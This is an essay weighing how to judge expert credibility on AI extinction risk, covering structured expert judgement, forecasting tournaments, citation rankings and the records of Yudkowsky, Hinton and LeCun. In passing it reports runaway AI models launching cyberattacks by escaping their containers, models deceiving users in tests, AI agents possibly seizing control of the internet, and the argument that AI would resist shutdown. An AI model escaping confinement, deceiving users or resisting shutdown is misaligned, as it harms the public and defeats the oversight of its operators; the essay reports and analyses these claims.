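The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to use such records when combining experts' opinions, and risk analysts have applied it to nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

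The analysts then count where the true values fell. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the high figure. To measure the mismatch, the analysts calculate

2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values in each range and *p* is the share that should be there. They convert this into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the expert's calibration score.

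An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62. An expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, and whose ranges therefore missed the truth half the time instead of a tenth of the time, gets about 0.0001. Cooke calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and in practice a few people often determine most of the combined answer.

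Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 studies and found that Cooke's weights did better than equal weights (a simple average) in all but one. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours the method. When they set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest, the advantage shrank, though it remained in most studies. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier found a less reliable advantage with a similar check. The evidence favours Cooke's method where good test questions exist, but for AI risk an analyst could write many such questions about benchmarks and none about extinction.

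### Do respected experts give better answers?

Organisers who can't test their experts usually judge them by reputation. Mark Burgman and colleagues tested how well this works in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), with 123 experts from a range of scientific and engineering fields. The participants rated their own expertise and one another's. They then estimated quantities from their fields that the researchers could check, saw their group's answers, discussed the differences and answered again.

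Burgman and colleagues found that experts largely agreed on which of their peers had high status, and that those with more experience, qualifications and publications were rated higher. But status was a poor guide to whose estimates were accurate. Discussion and feedback did more to improve accuracy, and the researchers recommend questioning a broad group in a structured way over looking for the most eminent person.

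The study included only experts, so it does not show that beginners would have done as well. The comparison of h-indexes with awards has the same limitation. Estimating quantities is also only one part of expertise. A senior scientist may be no better at it than a junior colleague but much better at noticing a flawed experiment.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

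The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
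| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also forecast nearly twice as much removal of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The experts expected faster technical progress in each of these cases, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

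Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have looked excellent on the risk of a pandemic throughout 2018, so doing well on such questions is weak evidence of an ability to foresee disasters. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between forecasters did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

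### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the levels that 11 measures of AI progress and its effects would reach by the end of the year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The respondents were unusual. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, compared with well under half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

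| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
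| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

For the first three rows, the starting figure includes o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024, or the best score around that time. The typical respondent's forecasts were close on most benchmarks, too low on cybersecurity, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Epoch AI considered whether people had misread the revenue question or started from an outdated figure, but concluded that the revenue forecasts were too low mostly because the companies had grown faster than anyone expected.

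The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework. On those three, the median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The respondents forecast benchmarks well but did not do well on these questions, which were the closest of the 11 to catastrophic risk, though three questions are too few to prove much.

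### Who has underestimated progress, and by how much

The writer Benjamin Todd makes the widest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done well by taking what those leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it within six to 18 months.

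Todd included his own forecasts. As a member of the expert panel LEAP, he predicted in 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored in detail, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

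The panel's longer forecasts for the same benchmark have been no more accurate. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then, and AI passed that score more than three years before the deadline. The panel includes some of the most cited scientists in AI. The readers of AI Digest, who are mostly junior, made much more accurate forecasts for this benchmark months before the panel did.

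The boldest forecast is not always the best. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July update raised the figure to 75%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

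Forecasters with good records can still be wrong. Ajeya Cotra ranked third of 421 in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. By early March, a newer model was estimated to manage tasks of roughly 12 hours, with a margin from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

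Todd's ranking of the groups is based on weaker evidence than the tournament's. He chose which forecasts to examine after the outcomes were known, and he compared them with events one by one instead of calculating a common score. Company leaders also make public forecasts when they have something bold to say, often without giving a probability. They know about unreleased models and can influence the outcomes, especially revenue. Their success is a reason to take their next technical forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than the people they beat.

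### A Millennium Prize problem, decades early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Most survey respondents thought it would be a long time before AI solved one of them.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as these, could solve one "without more input from humans". In their chart of expected dates, this milestone comes just after high-level machine intelligence, which respondents put at 2047. Todd reports a median date of about 2054 from AI Impacts' next round, in December 2024. LEAP's 2025 question was looser because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted a human solver.

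| Who forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance some time after 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 |
| Median LEAP expert | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 |

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof the next day. Kahn reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (2026) that OpenAI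 had already announced a solution to another of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

The proof came more than 20 years before the date to which the researchers had given even odds, but it may not meet the wording of their question. Claude did not solve the problem without further human input, because Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work. However, the survey asked when a leading laboratory *could* build such a system within a year if it chose to, and after November 2026 it is hard to argue that this is still decades away.

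Under LEAP's rules, the Riemann proof does not count yet either, because the Clay Institute must first accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He put the chance for 2027 at 2%, mainly because of that wait. If the answer for 2027 is "no", as those rules imply, his squared error will be 0.0004, while someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rules and answered 90% will get 0.81. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but under the same rules it would earn an excellent score. The Clay Institute has awarded a prize for only one of its seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, and took seven years after publication to do so. A similar delay would make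 the answer for 2030 "no" as well.

Even a proof that counted would not refute the forecasts by itself. A 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of success in 2026, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The researchers' date allows for an early success too. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years means about a 4.5% chance within the first two:

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 0.045

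A surprise of that size should lower our confidence in a forecaster, but not to zero. Suppose we trust two people equally, and one gave the event a 10% chance while the other gave it 40%. After it happens, the odds are 4 to 1 that the second has the better model. The case that forecasters have been too slow rests on many misses in the same direction, the most spectacular being the Riemann proof.

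### From capabilities to catastrophe

In the tournament, people who forecast the near future well did not give noticeably different estimates of long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in 2025 as those who expected it later.

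These results don't rule out that accuracy carries over. Thirty-eight questions on topics ranging from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices are a rough test of skill at forecasting AI, and forecasts on AI questions tend to be right or wrong together. A breakthrough that raises scores in mathematics, for example, will probably raise them in programming too. The formula for panel members with correlated errors also applies to questions. If the errors on the tournament's four AI questions have a correlation of 0.8, the four provide about as much information as 1.2 independent questions. Someone may therefore lead an AI ranking because one good guess about the speed of progress improved their score on many questions.

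That guess still matters for estimates of risk. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Consider only those two cases, and suppose someone had thought rapid progress 20% likely. The overall estimate would be

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

If this person concludes from the recent record that rapid progress is 80% likely, their estimate rises to 8.4%. So people who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress have a reason to raise their estimates of the danger. But the estimate only slightly more than doubles, while the specialists and superforecasters in the tournament differed on extinction by a factor of eight. The rest of that disagreement is about what powerful systems would do and whether people could stop them, and benchmark forecasts don't test judgement on either question.

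Long horizons also make it hard to rank experts by accuracy, because most people now making forecasts about 2100 will die before those forecasts can be scored. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Brier scores, where lower is better, can therefore be calculated only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001, one of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 25% scores 0.06. The lowest forecast always gets the best score, however large the danger was. The first two scores are also so close that a single ordinary question would outweigh the difference between them. Human extinction offers at most one trial, but with 100 independent risks of this kind,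 scorers could distinguish a 3% forecaster from a 0.38% forecaster, because the first would expect about three disasters and the second probably none.

The track records of AI forecasters also come from questions that differ from the ones that matter here. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. AI systems could answer thousands of questions cheaply, which would make it much easier to see whether skill in one area predicts skill in another.

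### Scoring events along the way

Defenders of forecasting reply that a catastrophe would probably not come without warning, and that people can score forecasts of the events leading up to it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP asks about cybercrime, the spread of authoritarian government and smaller disasters. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the cruxes sought by worried and sceptical forecasters were also events of this kind.

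Forecasts can help rank experts when the experts expect different things. Suppose a worried expert gives a 10% chance each year to an AI accident that kills at least 50 people, and a sceptic gives it 2%. One such accident next year would favour the worried expert by 5 to 1. Five years without one would favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.98⁵ / 0.9⁵), so telling them apart could take many years. Frequent events are more useful because forecasts of them can be checked sooner. Experts could predict each year's losses from cybercrime, for example, or how often tests will catch models deceiving their users.

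The reply works less well where both sides expect the same events but disagree about what would follow. A serious accident could mean that AI is more dangerous than the sceptics thought, or it could frighten governments into precautions that prevent a larger one. Someone can predict accidents accurately for years and still be wrong about what they lead to. But a record of predicting accidents would at least test whether a person understands how AI systems fail, which citation counts and benchmark forecasts don't.

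## Whether a rank shows that a risk researcher is credible

People who cite a researcher's rank in the dispute over AI risk seldom spell out how the rank supports their conclusion. MacDonald, for example, goes straight from a table of h-indexes to the view that Yudkowsky's warnings are fringe. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Citations measure how well a person has mastered AI research.
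2. Mastery of AI research brings good judgement about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. People with better judgement are more likely to be right.
4. So a low-ranked researcher who contradicts higher-ranked ones is probably wrong.

People who take the danger seriously use the same argument when they point to Hinton's and Bengio's citation counts, so a flaw in it weakens both sides' cases.

### From citations to being right

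A citation count most directly measures reputation. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) distinguishes a reputation for expertise from actual expertise, which means holding many true beliefs about a subject and being able to work out answers to new questions. A very high count is still evidence of expertise, because it is hard to collect 100,000 citations without understanding the subject when thousands of other researchers must have found the work worth using.

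Citations also miss people who know a great deal and publish little. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. A citation ranking would probably overlook Coxon, but Bengio, the most cited scientist alive, thought people should listen to him. Dong Jing's (董静) *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?") reports Bengio's response that scientists inside the leading laboratories often notice risks months before the public sees a model.

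There is a good argument that technical mastery helps a researcher judge the risk of catastrophe. Someone who builds AI systems can recognise an impossible scenario, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament the experts predicted AI benchmark results more accurately than the superforecasters did. But a catastrophe also depends on companies, governments and human error, and highly ranked researchers have misjudged even the technical part. Scott Fahlman, the second most cited respondent to the poll in MacDonald's article, wrote that recent advances lay in recognising patterns and not in more advanced planning. By September 2026 Bengio was warning that AI systems could plan over days or weeks. Yingxu Wang, the most cited respondent, wrote that intelligent machines could not access or modify the layer of software that constrains them. In summer 2026, runaway AI models launched cyberattacks, which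 Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, blamed on weak "containers", the software barriers meant to confine a program. Fahlman also said that AI would not be able to decide to take over within a couple of decades, and it is too early to check that forecast.

The philosopher Mizrahi points out that an expert's opinion is evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right on that kind of question. Nobody has shown that they are on questions about human extinction. In Burgman's experiment, status was a poor guide to accuracy on questions that researchers could check.

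### How far a rank should move a reader

Even if all three premises are true, "more likely to be right" may mean only slightly more likely. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a low-ranked researcher makes a claim and a high-ranked one denies it. In this invented example, the low-ranked researcher is right on such questions 55% of the time and the high-ranked one 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The claim is true if the low-ranked researcher is right and the high-ranked one is wrong, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. The claim is false if the reverse holds, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27.

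A reader who began at 50% has old odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.22 / 0.27, or about 0.81, which is a probability of 45%. The low-ranked researcher is "probably wrong", but only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The table also includes a reader who began at 20% and a case in which rank is closely related to accuracy.

| Rank and accuracy | Low-ranked researcher's accuracy | High-ranked researcher's accuracy | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 20% |
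|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly related | 55% | 60% | 45% | 17% |
| Strongly related | 70% | 95% | 11% | 3% |

The lower row is plausible for a question such as whether a training method is numerically stable. There is no evidence that anyone is right 95% of the time about the probability of extinction, so the upper row is probably closer to the truth for that question.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

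Rank is only one thing a layperson can use to judge a researcher's credibility. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A citation count belongs with credentials, since it reflects other experts' appraisal. Goldman notes that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them, because a university certifies students who have learned what their teachers consider fundamental. The best-credentialed members of a field may therefore share any blind spot the field has.

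Experts' arguments are the most direct evidence but the hardest to use, because many of their premises are "esoteric", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a practised debater can produce them without knowing more.

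Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because an esoteric claim can become easy to check. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check by looking. Claims about what AI will never do can also become easy to check, since a few years later anybody can type the question into a chatbot. Claims about extinction can't be checked this way, for the same reasons they can't be scored.

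### Why ten experts can be worth one

Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Write P(X | H) for the probability that X believes the claim if it is true. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The fraction on the right measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y is a devoted follower who believes whatever X believes, its numerator and denominator are both 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same holds if Y adopts X's opinion 80% of the time whether or not X is right, because 0.8 / 0.8 is also 1. Goldman concludes that Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That could be because Y ran a separate experiment or examined X's reasons closely enough to have caught a mistake.

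Whether researchers reached their views independently can make a large difference. Suppose ten high-ranked researchers, each right 60% of the time, reject the claim made by the low-ranked researcher in the weakly related case. A reader who began at 50% should drop to about 2% if the ten views are independent, but only to 45% if nine of the researchers are repeating the tenth.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that his proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If people choose whom to follow by looking at past results, a large following is evidence that the leader has a good record. The size of the following adds no further evidence once the reader has looked at the record too.

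Both camps in the AI dispute have this problem, since safety researchers and machine-learning researchers alike can pick up their views from colleagues. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading AI figures backed the warning in the days after Coxon resigned. One of them, Paul Christiano, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had worried about AI for years, so his view did not simply come from Coxon's post. But he had also written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, so their worries are not fully separate pieces of evidence.

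LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and shared a prize with him, yet he rejects Hinton's view of the danger from AI. Their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is not just following the other.

### The ranking of 1,372 climate researchers

The argument from rank is strongest when a ranking counts work on the disputed question itself. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had contributed to the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, or signed a public statement about climate change. They put 903 in a group convinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming and 472 in an unconvinced group, with three people in both. They then ranked everyone by number of climate publications and compared how often other researchers cited each person's leading papers.

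According to *Climate change sceptics are less 'credible' scientists, finds survey* (Dacey, 2010), about 97% of the most prolific climate researchers were convinced that humans are causing climate change. Only one of the top 50 and three of the top 100 were unconvinced. Around 80% of the unconvinced researchers had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with less than 10% of the convinced ones.

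Critics objected to nearly every step. Lorraine Whitmarsh, a social scientist, told Dacey that choosing people who had signed high-profile documents excluded researchers "behind the scenes" with perhaps less extreme views. She put the share of people who were neither convinced nor unconvinced at 26%. If that share applied to the leading researchers, about 72% of them would be convinced (0.97 × 74%) instead of 97%, though most of the rest would be undecided, not opposed. Anderegg and colleagues replied that people who stay silent are not necessarily undecided, and that surveys that asked climate researchers directly had found similar levels of agreement. One of those surveys also found 97% agreement, but among only 77 active climate specialists.

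The study counted all 619 IPCC contributors as convinced, although 501 of them had signed neither kind of statement. Anderegg and colleagues call this an assumption and say that the results were similar without it. They answer the charge that journals suppress sceptical papers by pointing out that their figures came from Google Scholar, which also covers journals friendly to sceptics. They add that 30% of a sample of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate in the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream researchers. This is a useful reply because journal editors don't control who gets a doctorate.

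Others called the study a blacklist. Anderegg and colleagues answered that they had published no names and had used only lists that people had signed voluntarily, though they linked to the source documents. In *What do climate scientists think?* (2010), the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig defended checking the credentials of anyone who publicly claims scientific expertise. They considered the rankings reasonable as long as nobody made too much of small differences, but noted that the database probably confused some people with similar names. They also wrote that greater expertise among the convinced doesn't show whose climate policy is right.

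A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared 224 climate contrarians who had published on climate change with 224 highly cited climate scientists. The scientists had published 12,665 articles and the contrarians 3,367, partly because the researchers had chosen the scientists for their citations. According to its *Addendum*, the study counted only articles on climate change, so an accomplished meteorologist could score nothing for work in meteorology alone. A similar rule for AI risk would remove nearly all of Hinton's and LeCun's citations.

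Climate researchers could also check their ideas against measurements. Temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases support the conclusion that human emissions are warming the planet, independently of any ranking of scientists, so outsiders could use the ranking to learn what the evidence already showed. Researchers can measure how AI models behave in tests, but they have no comparable record from which to estimate the chance of extinction.

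Counting only specialists also means something different for AI risk than for climate change. When some critics wanted to count only specialists in detecting human influence on the climate, Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would leave virtually no unconvinced researchers. Counting only AI safety researchers would likewise leave few who are unworried, but people often enter that field because they are already worried.

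### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. His publications include a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk and co-written papers on decision theory and on designing systems that let people correct them or switch them off. This work is good evidence that he knows the arguments for AI risk, several of which he developed. He has published no notable research on training neural networks, so his publications don't show skill in that area.

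Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed. In 2001, in his early twenties, he expected a small team at his institute to create an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a few insights might let a small project leap ahead of everyone else. So far, progress has mostly come from large companies spending heavily on data and computing power. He did better in late 2021, when he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8%, and superforecasters gave 2.3% the following year. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by about 2 to 1. These forecasts don't test his near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

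Critics say that Yudkowsky lacks training and experience in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and that his case relies on loose analogies. They argue that the debate depends entirely on whether deep learning produces systems alien enough to be deadly, so a person who misunderstands the method can't be confident of the answer. Defenders reply that respected specialists who do understand it also fear extinction. They add that wild disagreement among specialists is itself alarming, since nuclear physicists don't disagree like this about what will happen inside a reactor. The critics answer that a specialist can share Yudkowsky's worry without vouching for his technical competence.

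His competence matters more for some parts of the argument than for others. A person can argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown without knowing about deep learning. The claim that training will give AI goals nobody chose, and that developers will fail to correct them, depends heavily on how training works. Being nearly certain requires the most expertise, because it means ruling out every remedy that engineers might find. If the critics are right about his competence, readers should put much less trust in his near-certainty. They would have little reason to revise an estimate of 5% or 10%, since many people with the expertise he is said to lack give such figures.

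### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. He also co-wrote the 2012 paper on image recognition that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. These papers strongly support what he says about how networks learn. He also backed neural networks through decades when most AI researchers doubted them, and he turned out to be right about an important technical question.

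In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later radiologists were still in demand. He has since said that he meant only reading images and was wrong about the timing. He had misjudged how fast a technology would change an institution, and forecasts of AI catastrophe require many judgements of that kind.

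In May 2023 Hinton predicted, "without much confidence", that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, so that forecast can be checked between 2028 and 2043. His figures for extinction are less precise. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was greater than 10%, he said that 10% was not "unreasonable", according to Dong, but the summary above Dong's article gives the figure as "over 10%". Hinton added that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never created anything that might be more intelligent than they are, a difficulty that his papers on learning in networks don't remove.

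### Yann LeCun

LeCun developed convolutional networks, which recognise objects by looking for the same small patterns all over an image. Banks used them to read cheques in the 1990s. His publications are excellent evidence that he understands machine vision and learning in general, but they contain no measurement that supports his view that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He argues that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence and that engineers can build safe objectives into AI systems. An outsider can weigh that reasoning without knowing how often his work is cited.

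Several of his technical predictions have come due. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. In 2023 he argued that models which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time must go astray in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of leading the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

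(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 0.1%, the formula gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Models now routinely reach correct answers through much longer reasoning. The formula is sound, but it assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes. LeCun said that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign, and his defenders can argue that training models to check their own reasoning was such a redesign.

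These wrong predictions weaken the claim that language models are too limited to be dangerous. They don't refute his argument about goals, just as Hinton's wrong prediction about radiologists doesn't refute Hinton's warning.

### Money and careers

Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the difference may be because companies chose to fund analyses of better drugs. But if a sponsored analyst would praise a drug whether or not it was any good, the praise is no evidence that the drug is good, just as a blind follower's agreement is no evidence that the leader is right.

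Nearly everyone prominent in the AI dispute has something at stake. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, depends on donors who fear AI, and he has co-written a book on the subject. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which profits from AI, and then founded a company on the premise that today's language models are a dead end. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. His warnings reflect badly on his life's work, which is a reason to think they are sincere, but they have also made him far better known to the public.

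Company leaders' motives are harder to read. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. Slower work could cost Anthropic sales, but the warning also makes its products look powerful, and rules that slow everyone down can protect the firms already ahead. Coxon, who had just given up a job at Anthropic, insisted that such fears were "not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives tone them down in public. Giving up the job makes Coxon's denial more credible than one from the company's press office. Gomez wants AI rules that aren't led only by the large companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, which his own company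 competes with.

Such interests help a reader decide whom to believe only when one side has much more at stake than the other. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole research community is even harder for outsiders to detect. Its members may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, in which case their agreement is no reassurance. Safety researchers and commercial AI researchers both have a motive to do this. That motive is a reason to give their claims less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claims are false.

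### If the reader cannot judge the arguments

The best argument for relying on rank is that most people have no better way to tell which researchers are credible. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways people can decide whom to believe. They can judge the issue themselves, or they can judge how reliable the experts are. The paper calls the first extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. People who try it anyway may believe the most fluent speaker, and a single talk by Nate Soares moved many of his Harvard listeners. Deferring to highly ranked scientists at least protects people from being won over by a persuasive amateur.

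This is a good reason to judge the experts as well as their arguments, but rank isn't necessarily the best way to judge them. A reader with no technical training can find out whether an expert's predictions came true, who pays the expert, and whether the expert has answered a well-known objection. If these checks are inconclusive, the reader can remain uncertain instead of adopting the view of whoever ranks highest.

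A reader with this kind of uncertainty can still form a usable estimate. Suppose a high-ranked expert puts a risk at 0.1% and a low-ranked one puts it at 20%. A reader who trusts them 55 to 45, roughly as in the weakly related case, gets an average of about 9%. Even trust of 89 to 11 gives about 2.3%, more than twenty times the high-ranked expert's figure. Anyone could raise the average by naming a high number, so how much the reader trusts each person has to depend on that person's arguments and record.

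Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) made a related argument in *Reply to Aarstad*. A critic had said that the dominant view of climate change might later prove wrong, and they replied that managing risk is a more relevant framework than waiting to find out. People insure their houses, for example, without knowing whether there will be a fire.

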